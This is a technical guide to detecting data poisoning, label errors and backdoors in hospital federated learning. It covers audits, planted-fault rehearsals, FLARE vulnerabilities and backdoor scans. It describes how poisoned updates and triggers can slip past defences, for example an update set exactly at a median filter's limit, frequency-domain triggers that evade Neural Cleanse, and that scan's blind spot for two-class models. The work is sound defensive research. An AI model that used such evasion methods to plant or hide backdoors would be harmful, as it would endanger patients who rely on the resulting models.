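When a hospital has a good reason to change its data, such as a patient withdrawing consent, it can issue a new signed manifest and record what changed. PCORnet also tracks changes, on a larger scale, by flagging a member if a table loses more than 5% of its patients or records from one refresh to the next.

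#### Checking the number of cases

FedAvg weights each site by the case count it reports. An attacker could lie about its count, but an honest hospital can also count the wrong thing. Suppose the five invented hospitals train on CT scans with 200 slices each. If E counts slices while the other four count patients, it reports 160,000 instead of 800, and its weight rises from 8% to 95%.

The consortium should define what counts as a case and count the entries in each manifest. Someone at the hospital who doesn't work on the project can compare the total with the department's records of how many such scans it performed. The coordinator should then set each hospital's weight from the agreed count and ignore any different count sent with the updates.

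### How many records should people check?

The hospital needs a blind relabelling audit to check what automatic rules can't, such as whether an X-ray really shows pneumonia. An expert labels a random sample of cases without seeing the existing labels, because a reviewer who sees "normal" may be inclined to agree.

Someone outside the hospital should pick the audit sample from the frozen manifest. If staff could choose the sample, or change labels after learning which cases were in it, the audit would be weak evidence about the remaining cases.

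The necessary sample depends mainly on the share of faulty records. If a share p of the records is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n records includes at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the chance to 95% and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p when p is small

The formula treats each pick as independent, so it slightly overstates the number when a site draws each record only once.

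| Faulty records | Share | Records to check for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 250 of hospital E's 800 | 31% | 8 |
| The error rate that Zenk and colleagues found | 10.4% | 28 |
| 250 of one site's 20,000 | 1.25% | 239 |
| 250 somewhere among 1,000,000 at 50 sites | 0.025% | About 12,000 |

The last two rows are close to the poisoning example from Abtahi and colleagues, who thought such a small share would escape statistical checks. But auditing 12,000 records across 50 sites means about 239 per site, the same as for one site alone. The total is large only because every site has to do the audit, since nobody knows which one has the fault. At one minute per X-ray, the audit would take about four hours per site and 200 hours in total. Outlining tumours would take much longer.

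A small hospital has to check a larger fraction of its data than a large one to find rare faults. If 1% of hospital E's 800 cases are wrong, it must check about 250 of them, or nearly a third, for a 95% chance of including at least one wrong case.

These figures assume that a reviewer would recognise a faulty record. If reviewers recognise only half of the faulty records, the sample of 239 must grow to 478. If they recognise none, as might happen with clean-label poisoning, no sample is large enough. A reviewer who looks only at the diagnosis might also miss a small backdoor trigger in the corner of an image, but should still notice the image's false label.

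Reviewers could also find a poisoned record and still miss the attack. A sample of 239 would contain about three of the 250 poisoned records. If the site also had honest errors in 10% of its cases, the sample would include about 24 of those, and the three poisoned records might look like honest errors too. Reviewers should therefore look for patterns among the errors, such as the same false label, scanner or export date.

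#### Telling a convention from a mistake

The reviewer and the hospital will disagree about some cases even if neither has made a mistake. In the prostate tissue collection that Bujotzek and colleagues used, experts disagreed so much that even the consensus labels were doubtful. Having a second reviewer label the same sample can show how much disagreement to expect.

The direction of disagreement can also help reviewers distinguish a different labeling threshold from random errors. Suppose reviewers check 100 X-rays from hospital D, about half of which show an enlarged heart, and disagree with D on 20. If D reported an enlarged heart in 18 of those 20, it probably uses a lower threshold, because random errors would be split more evenly. The consortium can then agree on one threshold, and D can relabel its borderline cases.

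#### Choosing suspicious cases first

Reviewers can use a model to find label errors by checking the cases where it disagrees most with the existing labels. Zenk and colleagues ranked 1,201 cases by how closely an earlier contest's winning model matched the reference outlines. The lowest-scoring 20% (240 cases) contained 68 of the 125 cases with major errors, or 54.4%. A random sample of the same size would contain about 25.

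However, this approach misses errors that the model also makes. If the model has learned to label blood as tumour, its labels will match those of annotators who make the same mistake. The approach also can't show how common errors are across the site, since the sample isn't random. A hospital with the resources to do so should check both a random sample and the lowest-scoring cases.

### Training a trial model

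Each hospital should next train a model on only its own data and test it on a shared reference set, a small collection of cases whose labels several experts have checked. FeTS shows that a consortium can assemble such a set. It gathered 332 cases in one place from sites that took no part in training, although it used them to evaluate finished models rather than to decide which sites could join.

This test can expose faults that affect most of a site's data. If a hospital has swapped the labels "pneumonia" and "normal" throughout, its model will rank healthy patients above sick ones. An area under the ROC curve that should have been 0.85 would be about 0.15. A value well below 0.5 strongly suggests reversed labels. Scans that were mirrored without their outlines would also produce a very poor model. But a few wrong labels among thousands would barely change the score.

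A low score isn't enough to exclude a hospital. In the brain tumour experiment by Sheller and colleagues, models from single institutions did much worse than the federated model, with no known fault in the data. A small hospital's model will usually score worse than a large one's, and a children's hospital's model may do badly on a reference set of adults. The consortium can compare the score with those of models trained on equally small samples at other hospitals, then look at the cases where the hospital's model failed.

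The consortium can also run an existing model on each hospital's data. Before their contest, Zenk and colleagues ran a reference model at every site, first on simple test cases and then on real local ones. Problems with the simple cases suggested a technical fault, while problems with the local cases suggested a fault in the data.

### Checking the software

Every site should run the same code to prepare its data and train on it. The consortium can pin the versions by listing each program and library with its version number and hash, then signing the list. Each hospital can set its computer not to start training if anything differs from the list. The list should include the starting model, because a corrupted one would reach every site.

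A signature shows who released the code and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is free of faults, so someone still has to read it. In FeTS, the hospitals' security teams reviewed the source code, which was easier because it was public. Once training starts, hardware attestation can show that the code running is the approved code.

Identical software can behave differently on different machines. To test for this, each site can process the same artificial scan and compare the output with the expected one, allowing for small rounding differences. This would also catch a skipped processing step, such as removing the skull from the image.

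A consortium should leave time to fix problems before the first round. Zenk and colleagues needed several weeks to set up 32 sites, even after a trial at a few of them. Technical faults still prevented five sites from running all the models. FeTS began training with a smaller group of sites to test the whole process and fix network problems, then expanded.

#### Published flaws in NVIDIA FLARE

Federated learning software can give an attacker a way in. In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) announced fixes for three flaws in FLARE, its federated learning software. All three affect versions before 2.7.2.

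- The most serious is in the dashboard. An attacker without an account could bypass its access controls and might then tamper with data or run code, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10.
- Another is in the way FLARE unpacks messages. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* warns that a malicious message might lead to code execution on the computer that receives it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity of 8.8.
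- The third could expose information and has a severity of 6.5, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026).

GitLab's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) describes an older flaw similar to the message flaw. FLARE versions before 2.1.4 also unpacked untrusted messages unsafely, which could let an attacker on the network run code.

An attacker who can run code on a hospital's training machine can alter its updates directly, so checks on records and labels would not prevent this. These entries describe what an attacker could do and don't report any attack on a hospital. Other federated learning software may have similar unpublished flaws.

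Pinning software versions can make this worse if nobody updates them. A consortium that pinned FLARE 2.7.1 before the bulletin would keep all three flaws until it changed its list. The consortium should name someone to watch for security notices and agree in advance on how to pause training for an update. After an update, each site should process the artificial scan again, since the new software might prepare images differently.

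The software's settings need checking too. OpenFL, which FeTS used, can create the digital certificates that identify each site, but Foley and colleagues say this feature is only for testing. For real use among institutions, they recommend certificates from an outside authority. OpenFL also limits the coordinator to tasks that the sites have approved in advance, so the coordinator can't send them arbitrary commands. A hospital should confirm that its own software has a similar limit and that it is switched on.

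## How can a federation be tested with planted faults?

A consortium can rehearse its training on public or synthetic data, plant one known fault at a time, and measure how much harm each fault does and whether anyone notices. No standards body appears to have published such an integrity test for hospital federations, so each consortium has to assemble its own.

Several standards come close. ITU's *Security requirements and measures of federated machine learning* (2024), a draft from the UN's telecommunications agency, reached the last stage before approval in June 2026. IEEE (2024), the engineers' association, publishes recommended practice 2986-2023, which covers malicious and accidental failures, fault recovery and risk evaluation. Neither was written specifically for hospitals. ITU's *Federated Learning & Distributed AI* also describes assessment criteria for federated learning platforms,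 but its examples are account management, control of participants and encryption performance, not poisoning.

In health care, the closest thing to a planted-fault test comes from MPAI, an international standards group. The test checks whether the requests and models that participants exchange have the correct data format, so a model trained on swapped labels would pass.

Researchers have no common procedure either. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) say in *Decoding FL Defenses* that no guidelines exist for evaluating defences against poisoning, and that subtle flaws in experiments create a false sense of security.

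However, published studies supply most of the parts for a rehearsal:

- Raggio and colleagues compared clean training with rising doses of noise at each centre in turn.
- Malkani trained models without the faulty hospital, to separate the harm from the attack from the loss of that hospital's data.
- Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 15 attacks, including one that copies another site's update.
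- Han, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *FedSecurity*, included sites that send an update without doing any training.
- Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, kept training after an attack stopped, to see how long a backdoor lasted.
- Chen and colleagues measured stability over the last rounds.
- *ByzFL* provides a worst-case score and attacks that adjust to the defence.

The pass marks are not from any of these studies and rely on ordinary statistics.

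### Setting up the rehearsal

The rehearsal needs its own server, certificates and storage, with no connection to the production coordinator. Testers can copy software and settings from production, but they must never move a rehearsal model into production, even as a starting point for training, because a planted trigger creates a working backdoor in the model.

The test data should resemble the real federation's data. Some public medical datasets, such as the three that Malkani used, keep the original division between institutions. Testers can also divide a public dataset themselves and give each simulated site the same share of cases and diagnoses as the hospital it represents. Differences in scanners and labelling are harder to imitate, so a filter that rarely rejects honest sites in the test may reject them more often in the real federation.

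The rehearsal must also use the same combining rule as production. Dao and colleagues found that some studies weight FedAvg by cases and others weight every site equally. In the invented federation, equal weights would raise hospital E's weight from 0.08 to 0.20 and make a false case count useless to an attacker. A rehearsal with the wrong weights would therefore give misleading results for both faults at hospital E and false case counts.

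The people watching for faults should not know whether a run contains a fault, which site is faulty, or when the fault starts. Otherwise the test will overstate how quickly they would notice a real fault.

#### Clean reference runs

Testers start with several clean reference runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the cases. The slight, normal variation in their final scores shows how large a change must be before a planted fault is the likely cause. Ten runs are enough for a rough estimate. If production always starts from the same pretrained model, the clean runs should too, and the seed then changes only the order of the cases and other random steps.

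Two further sets of clean runs are useful. One is run with the defences switched off, to measure how much the defences themselves harm the model. Han and colleagues found that nearly all existing defences reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. They suggest activating a defence only after detecting an attack, but then protection depends on the detector. The other set leaves out each site in turn, as Malkani did, to measure the loss that even a perfect defence could not prevent.

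### Which faults should testers plant?

The table gives a minimum catalogue for federated learning. The doses are suggestions.

| Fault | How testers plant it | Low, middle and high dose | Closest published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Swap "pneumonia" and "normal" in the training data | 10%, 30% and 100% of cases | Zhang and colleagues |
| Noise | Mix random noise into the images | 10%, 50% and 100% noise | Raggio and colleagues |
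| Harmless test trigger | Add a small square to some normal X-rays and label them "pneumonia" | 1%, 10% and 30% of cases | Dao and colleagues |
| Oversized update | Multiply the update | 2, 5 and 15 times | Zhang and colleagues |
| False case count | Multiply the reported count | 2, 10 and 200 times | Dao and colleagues, who describe the risk |
| Stale or copied update | Resend an old update or send another site's | 1, 5 and 10 rounds old; also an exact copy | Zhang and colleagues; Han and colleagues |

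The lowest dose of flipped labels is close to the 10.4% rate of major annotation errors that Zenk and colleagues found in brain tumour scans, so it shows what ordinary carelessness might do. The highest multiplier for oversized updates is large enough for any of the five hospitals to replace the shared model in one round. A 200-fold case count simulates a hospital that counts CT slices instead of patients.

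Testers should plant one fault at a time, because two faults could partly cancel or hide each other. They should also vary when the fault starts and include runs where it appears only in the last round.

Testing six faults at three doses in each of five hospitals requires 90 combinations. A consortium can reduce this to 54 by testing the middle dose at every hospital and the other two doses only at the largest and smallest. The largest hospital has the most influence under FedAvg. The smallest may have the most unusual updates, so testing there shows whether the defences can distinguish a fault from a legitimate difference.

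#### Simple faults and coding errors

Tests should include crude faults as well as sophisticated ones, because crude faults can do more damage. Zhang and colleagues averaged the results of each attack over many defences. On CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday images, accuracy was 71.2% without an attack, 50.3% when malicious sites sent random noise and 54.2% when they reversed their updates. A subtler attack, which shifts each value slightly away from the honest average, reduced accuracy only to 70.1%. They attribute this weak result to an attack setting that was too low for the dataset, so a badly tuned attack can make a defence look better than it is.

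A copied update can be hard to notice because its size and direction look normal. Suppose hospital E's software mistakenly sends A's update of +0.020 instead of E's own −0.050. In the round shown in the first section, the shared parameter would move by +0.0142 instead of +0.0086, and E's patients would have no influence on the model.

Testers also need to check their own code. Dao and colleagues found that most published backdoor attacks add the trigger after the software has preprocessed the image. A real trigger would already be in the image before preprocessing, so cropping or rescaling might remove or weaken it. In one published attack, the code gave poisoned images pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much less effective once Dao and colleagues corrected this. Testers should therefore add the square to the original image file.

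#### Extra faults for split learning

Shabbir and colleagues sort attacks on split learning into four classes, three that aim to steal information and one, model manipulation, that aims to corrupt the model. They place hijacked training among the first three, but an integrity rehearsal should include it too.

| Fault | How testers plant it | Low, middle and high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Altered activations | A site adds a fixed pattern to the activations of chosen cases | 1%, 10% and 30% of cases |
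| Altered labels | A site sends false labels with correct activations | 10%, 30% and 100% of cases |
| Gradients for the wrong task | The coordinator trains on another label, such as which scanner took the image | 20%, 50% and 100% of batches |

In U-shaped split learning, a site can calculate the loss with false labels, and the coordinator can simulate training on the wrong task by returning gradients from an unrelated batch.

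Testers should start the coordinator's fault at the first batch in some runs and after several hundred normal batches in others, to see whether the hospitals keep checking their gradients. If hospitals train in turn, testers should plant each site fault at both the first and the last hospital. The first hospital's corrupted layers pass through every other hospital, and training there may repair them, but no hospital trains after the last one.

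### What should testers measure?

To find the loss at the worst-hit site, testers subtract the model's score at each hospital in the planted run from its average score there in the clean runs, then take the largest difference. They should include the faulty hospital, because its patients may also depend on the model. The test labels must be correct at every hospital, even where the training labels are false.

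To measure the **attack success rate**, testers add the square to normal X-rays that the model has not seen and count how many it classifies as pneumonia. They should also test the same X-rays without the square, to tell a backdoor from a general loss of accuracy.

**Rounds until detection.** Testers count the rounds from the first faulty update to the first alarm that names the right site. In split learning, they can count batches instead.

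Testers measure the share of honest hospitals that the alarm wrongly flags at least once during a run. They should also record which hospitals these are, since the alarm may keep flagging the same one.

**Stability across rounds.** Testers can use the two measures from Chen and colleagues, the average and the fluctuation, but calculate them over more than the last tenth of the rounds. A tenth of a 20-round run like that of Raggio and colleagues is only two rounds, so the last five would be a better choice.

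To test recovery, testers remove the faulty site and count the rounds until both accuracy and the attack success rate return to their normal ranges. They track both because accuracy may recover while a backdoor remains. Dao and colleagues continued for 300 rounds after the attack stopped, while that whole hospital run lasted only 20. A consortium can compare continued training with restoring a model saved before the fault began.

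#### Why an average over faults can mislead

Testers should judge a defence by its worst result, because one that does well on average can still fail completely against some attacks. In tests on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that norm clipping raised average accuracy under model poisoning from 62.4% to 77.9%. But against attacks that corrupt the training data, mostly backdoors, it reduced the attacks' average success rate only from 76.7% to 75.6%.

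*ByzFL* calculates a worst-case score by taking the highest accuracy the model reached at any time under each attack, then the lowest of these figures. Using the highest accuracy is too generous for hospitals, because a model that scored 90% in round 12 and 60% in round 20 would count as 90%, although the hospitals might well release the round 20 version. The average accuracy over the last five rounds is a better basis for comparing faults.

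### How can clean runs set the pass marks?

Suppose the five invented hospitals rehearse a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. They make ten clean runs and then four runs, with different seeds, for each planted fault. At each hospital, they measure the area under the ROC curve multiplied by 100. The largest loss that chance would plausibly explain is:

limit = 2.82 × s × √(1/10 + 1/k)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the hospital's clean scores, and k is the number of runs with the fault. The figure 2.82 comes from the t-distribution and applies to ten clean runs. It gives each hospital a 1% chance of exceeding its limit by luck, so the chance that at least one of the five does is at most 5%. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve and vary about as much with the fault as without it.

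All the scores in the table are invented. The last two columns show the losses when 30% of one hospital's labels are flipped.

| Hospital | Clean average | Standard deviation | Limit, four runs | Loss, fault at E | Loss, fault at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| B | 89.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| C | 88.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| D | 87.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
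| E | 84.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.7 |

The federation passes when the fault is at E, because every loss is within its limit. It fails at all five hospitals when the fault is at A. The average loss, weighted by cases, is then 2.1 points, but the loss at E is 3.7. If clean runs without A showed a loss of 1.4 points at E, the flipped labels would account for the other 2.3.

A pass mark based only on clean runs can be too lenient, because the more the clean scores vary, the larger the loss the test allows. Hospital E's scores vary the most, and with only one run per fault its limit would be 3.3 points. Clinicians should therefore decide in advance how much loss is tolerable at any hospital. If they choose 2 points, three runs per fault are not quite enough, because E's limit would be 2.04 points. Four runs would lower it to 1.84.

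If each of 54 combinations has a 5% chance of failing by luck, there could be about three false failures. The consortium can repeat narrow failures with new seeds, but it should agree on the rule for repeats beforehand. Otherwise, testers may keep repeating a run until it passes.

#### Pass marks for triggers and alarms

The trigger needs its own limit because a clean model also makes mistakes. Suppose the clean models misclassify as pneumonia 6% of the normal X-rays that contain the square, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. With four runs per fault, the limit is 8%. If planting the trigger at E raises the rate to 41%, the federation fails, even if every hospital's ordinary score is within its limit.

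Testers can use the updates from the clean runs to set the alarm threshold. Ten runs of 20 rounds with five hospitals give 1,000 honest updates. A threshold that flags 10 of them, or 1%, can still flag one hospital's updates much more often. If 9 of the 10 came from hospital E, which has the most unusual patients, the alarm would flag 4.5% of E's 200 updates. If the flags were independent, E would then have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm in a 20-round run.

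The consortium could require three flags within five rounds before it acts. This would reduce isolated false alarms, but it would detect a fault in the third faulty round at the earliest, and would never catch one planted only in the last round. It might not help E much either, because an unusual hospital is likely to be unusual for several rounds in a row.

A detection test can reasonably count as passed if the alarm comes before any hospital's loss exceeds its limit. If flipped labels at hospital A push hospital E's loss over its limit in round 7, an alarm in round 5 passes and one in round 12 fails. For a backdoor, the alarm should come before the attack success rate exceeds its limit.

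### Which test software is available?

Researchers have published several free test benches, which are programs that simulate a federation and plant attacks in it. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the older ones. The table compares six test benches, whose papers cover federated learning but do not describe tests of split learning.

| Test bench | Faults it covers | Data | Number of sites |
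|---|---|---|---|
| *ByzFL* | Flipped labels, reversed updates and attacks tuned to the combining rule | Digits in its examples; accepts other data | Examples with 5 and 10 honest sites |
| Blades, by Li and colleagues | Attacks that make the whole model worse, but not backdoors | General, with a focus on connected devices | Adjustable; all sites take part in every round |
| FLPoison, by Zhang and colleagues | 15 attacks, including backdoors and copied updates | Digits and everyday objects | 20 in its published data split |
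| FedSecurity, by Han and colleagues | Poisoning, backdoors, updates without training, and attacks on privacy | General, including language models | Adjustable |
| BackFed, by Dao and colleagues | 14 backdoor attacks | Images and text, none medical | 100 to 660,120 |
| TFLlib, by Chen and colleagues | Backdoors and attacks that make the whole model worse | Images, text and tables, including hospital discharge records | 100, with 10 in each round |

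ByzFL seems the best starting point for a small consortium. One of its examples divides data among five sites, and testers can use its attacks and combining rules separately from its simulator. They would still need FLPoison or BackFed for the trigger. FedSecurity can also run on separate devices, which is closer to a hospital network than simulating every site on one machine.

None of these tools provides everything needed for a hospital rehearsal. A consortium would have to add medical data divided by institution, write its own faults for split learning, and add false case counts to BackFed, which gives every site equal weight. Programming these faults would take much less work than preparing realistic data.

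### Does passing known attacks say anything about new ones?

Stopping a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop others. An attacker can read the same papers as the consortium and design an update that the defence accepts. Li and colleagues ran about 1,500 trials and concluded that earlier studies may have overrated defences by testing them under too few conditions.

A catalogue of planted faults is more informative about accidents than about deliberate attacks. A faulty data export doesn't change to avoid detection, so a defence that handles swapped labels in the test will probably handle similar swaps in production. Deliberate attacks require adaptive testing, in which the tester knows the defence and searches for the most harmful update that gets past it.

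Suppose five hospitals each send an update to one parameter. Four are honest and send 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, while the fifth tries several values. The coordinator drops any update more than 0.05 from the median of all five and averages the rest.

| Malicious update | Does the coordinator keep it? | Combined update | Shift from the honest average of 0.105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | No | 0.105 | 0 |
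| 0.04 | No | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Yes | 0.094 | 0.011 |
| 0.09 | Yes | 0.102 | 0.003 |

A test with −5 alone would suggest that the defence works perfectly, but the search shows that 0.05, exactly at the limit, reduces the combined update by about a tenth.

*ByzFL* automates this kind of search for two attacks. It tests a range of attack strengths and uses the one that moves the combined update furthest from the average of the honest updates. The simulated attacker can see all the honest updates, as Malkani's could.

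The search covers only the kinds of attack that someone has programmed. It also maximises distance rather than harm to patients, and a backdoor might need only a small change in the right direction. An optimised attack isn't always the worst one. In one ByzFL experiment with ten honest sites and two malicious ones, the trimmed mean did well against an optimised attack but worse against two others.

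A consortium can also give an outside tester the code, the combining rule and the alarm thresholds, and a fixed amount of time to defeat the defence. The tester should report the worst result and how much effort it took. The tester can also keep a few faults secret from the people who tune the defence, because a defence tuned on the whole catalogue may work only against the faults in it. Once the secret faults have led to changes in the defence, the next rehearsal needs new secret faults.

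## What should be checked during training and before the model is released?

During training, a consortium should log every update, test the shared model at every hospital each round, and occasionally test each hospital's own model on the others' data. Before release, it should test the finished model at a hospital that took no part in training, check results by patient group, compare the model with the previous version, and scan it for hidden triggers. The records must also be good enough for an investigation months later, because nobody knows during real training whether there is a fault, whereas testers in a rehearsal know which fault they planted.

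### What should the coordinator record?

For each update, the coordinator should record its sender, size, direction relative to the other updates, and case count, along with hashes of the update and the software. The coordinator can't do this under secure aggregation. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes a more detailed log that records 28 features of each model a site returns. Keeping this log requires no patient data or trusted reference set.

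A log of each hospital's updates can reveal a slow attack that looks normal in any single round. If a hospital sends 20 updates of size 1, their sum has a size of about √20, or 4.5, when they point in unrelated directions, but 20 when they all point the same way. Honest differences between hospitals can also produce a large sum, so it justifies only further investigation.

The coordinator should also save the updates themselves and every round's shared model. A network with 11 million parameters takes up about 44 MB, so saving 20 rounds with five hospitals takes only about 5 GB.

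Each hospital should test every new shared model on cases it held back from training. In the FeTS brain tumour federation, Pati and colleagues had each site hold back 20% of its cases, and they chose the final model from those produced in all rounds. Choosing from all rounds gives some protection against sabotage in the last one, but not against a backdoor, which needn't lower the scores on the held-back cases.

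Scores from small hospitals also vary a lot by chance. If hospital E holds back 160 of its 800 cases for testing and 10% of those show pneumonia, it has 16 pneumonia cases. One extra miss lowers the measured sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the model finds, by about 6 percentage points.

In split learning, both sides can log the size of the activations and gradients in each batch. Test scores are less reliable in this setting because a dishonest coordinator could answer test queries with a different model from the one it is training.

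### Is the model bad, or the test set?

When the shared model scores badly at one hospital, the model may perform poorly on that hospital's data, or the hospital's test labels may be wrong. A table showing how each hospital's own model scores on every other hospital's data can help distinguish these explanations.

Suppose each of the five invented hospitals trains a pneumonia model on its own data, and each then tests all five models. Many of Hospital B's training labels are wrong, and so are many of Hospital D's test labels. The invented scores are areas under the ROC curve, multiplied by 100.

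| Model | Tested at A | At B | At C | At D | At E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 90 | 87 | 86 | 61 | 82 |
| B's | 64 | 66 | 62 | 54 | 60 |
| C's | 86 | 85 | 88 | 60 | 81 |
| D's | 85 | 84 | 83 | 62 | 80 |
| E's | 82 | 81 | 80 | 58 | 84 |
| Shared | 90 | 88 | 87 | 61 | 85 |

B's corrupted training data produces a low row because B's model scores poorly everywhere. D's corrupted test set produces a low column because every model scores poorly there, although D's own model scores well at A, B, C and E. The shared model's scores alone would have shown a problem at D but not at B.

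If D had made the same mistake in its training and test labels, its model would do well at D and badly elsewhere, while the other models would do badly at D. A children's hospital with correct labels could produce the same pattern, so someone would still have to look at D's cases.

Baid, Pati and colleagues (2022) published a real table of this kind in *Federated Learning for the Classification of Tumor Infiltrating Lymphocytes*. They trained models to detect immune cells in images of tumour tissue, and divided the images among eight simulated sites by cancer type. The scores are balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without immune cells.

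Site 4's model scored 0.86 on its own data but only 0.56 at site 3 and 0.63 at site 7. It was trained on rectal cancer images from just 32 patients, and the paper reports no fault in those images, so low scores at other sites can come from a narrow training set rather than faulty data.

At site 6, every model scored at least 0.93, and the site's own model scored 1.00. Baid and colleagues found that the site's test set contained only images without immune cells. A model that never detected immune cells would also have scored 1.00. Columns with unusually high scores therefore need checking too.

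Different models often score low on the same hospital's data. Zenk and colleagues ran 41 tumour models at 32 institutions and found that the best models' scores varied much more between institutions than between models at the same institution. Low scores at an institution can come from difficult scans as well as from bad labels.

With five hospitals, filling in the table takes 25 tests, plus five for the shared model. Each hospital's own model must also be sent to the others, and it may reveal more about that hospital's patients than the shared model does.

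### Does the model work at a hospital that took no part?

A hospital outside the training group provides test data that no participant could have corrupted. Testing on this data also shows how the model performs on new scanners and patients. *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Imaging Diagnostics* (2021), a study of heart imaging, argues that developers need to estimate this performance because hospitals outside the group should be able to use the model.

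A federated model can perform much worse at clinics that took no part in training. In *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), a model trained across 33 clinics had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.617 at those clinics and 0.550 at outside clinics. Guessing would score 0.5. A model trained on pooled data scored 0.656 at the outside clinics. Federated models trained across 40 and 50 clinics scored 0.562 and 0.554 there, little better than the 33-clinic model.

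A drop like this doesn't show that anyone corrupted the data. The consortium can run the previous version at the same outside hospital. If the previous version still does well there and the new one doesn't, the hospital's patients are probably not the cause.

Good average results can also hide failures. In Zenk and colleagues' contest, the best model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions but failed on individual cases, both at institutions that had contributed training data and at ones that hadn't. Testers should therefore look at the worst cases from the outside hospital as well as the average.

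### How many patients does a test need?

Suppose the previous version finds 90% of pneumonia cases and the new version finds only 80%. If the consortium tests the two versions on separate patients, each version needs this many patients with pneumonia:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 199

Here 0.85 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power).

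The table applies the same formula to other falls. The last column shows how many patients each version would need if one in 100 had the disease.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Diseased patients per version | All patients per version |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 686 | 68,600 |
| 80% | 199 | 19,900 |
| 70% | 62 | 6,200 |
| 50% | 20 | 2,000 |

Testing both versions on the same patients requires fewer patients, because the comparison depends only on those for whom the versions give different results. Suppose that in 12% of patients with pneumonia only the old version detects the disease, and in 2% only the new version does. The consortium then needs about 108 patients with pneumonia in total, instead of 199 for each version.

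These numbers are a serious problem for rare diseases. If the whole federation has 100 cases of a rare lung disease and holds back 20 for testing, it can reliably detect only a large drop in sensitivity, such as to about 50%. Experts should then review each missed case, since the test score will show little.

The same problem affects results by age, sex, ethnicity or scanner, because each group needs its own 199 diseased patients. Testing ten groups separately at the 5% level also gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Using a 0.5% level for each group lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the number of diseased patients needed per group from 199 to 338.

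#### Testing a known trigger

If the consortium suspects a particular trigger, such as a white square, it can measure the attack success rate as in a rehearsal. The formula for auditing records also gives the number of images needed to show with 95% confidence that the trigger works less than 1% of the time:

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n = 299

The model passes if the trigger fails to set off the backdoor on all 299 test images. If the trigger works once, the consortium needs to test 473 images in total, with no second success. A success counts only if adding the trigger square changes the model's answer.

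Normal X-rays are easy to find, but if the attacker wants to hide a rare cancer, the testers need 299 images of that cancer. If the testers have only 20 images and the trigger fails on all of them, they can show only that it works less than 14% of the time.

This calculation can't be used for an unknown trigger. Testing the model on ten thousand ordinary X-rays can't show how it responds to a trigger, such as a square, that appears in none of them, and the attacker decides when the trigger appears.

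### Can a scan find an unknown trigger?

Scans can find some unknown triggers, but a clean result is weak evidence that a medical model has none. Neural Cleanse, a well-known scan, works backwards from the model's answers, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes. For each possible answer, it looks for the smallest change to the images that makes the model give that answer. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be a trigger. The scan calculates:

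index = |smallest change − median change| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the changes from their own median. An index above 2 raises the alarm.

This formula can't work for a model with only two answers, such as "pneumonia" and "normal". Suppose the smallest changes have sizes 10 and 90. The median is 50, both sizes are 40 away from it, and the index is 40 / (1.4826 × 40), or 0.67. Any other two unequal sizes also give 0.67, so the model always passes.

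The scan can also miss triggers in models with more possible answers. *FIBA* (2021) presents an attack on medical images that hides the trigger in an image's frequencies instead of adding a visible patch. The scan's index stayed below 2 for this attack, so the scan did not flag it.

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, though its models were not medical. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, conclude that working backwards to find the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but it takes a lot of computing. Looking for statistical oddities in the parameters is quicker, but it works best on small models when testers have a reference set of models. A consortium that has rehearsed with planted triggers may already have such a set.

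Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut without any attack. For example, a pneumonia model might respond to a marker that appears mostly on X-rays of very sick patients. A shortcut found by a scan is worth fixing even if no attacker caused it.

#### Scanning the training records

Each hospital can also use the finished model to scan its own training records. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines two such scans, both based on the network's internal values for each image. One ranks the images in each class by how unusual those values are. The other splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one if it contains at most 35% of the images.

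On small chest X-rays with a white square as the trigger, the combined scan separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly. The scan was needed because checking the model's accuracy would not have exposed the backdoor. With 1% or 5% of the images poisoned, the backdoor worked at least 98.9% of the time, while accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the clean model's 86.6%.

When 10% of a set of everyday photographs was poisoned, the scan's grouping method flagged nothing in any of five runs and its ranking was barely better than chance, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. The grouping method probably flagged nothing because of its 35% limit, since half the images in the target class (5,000 of 10,000) were poisoned.

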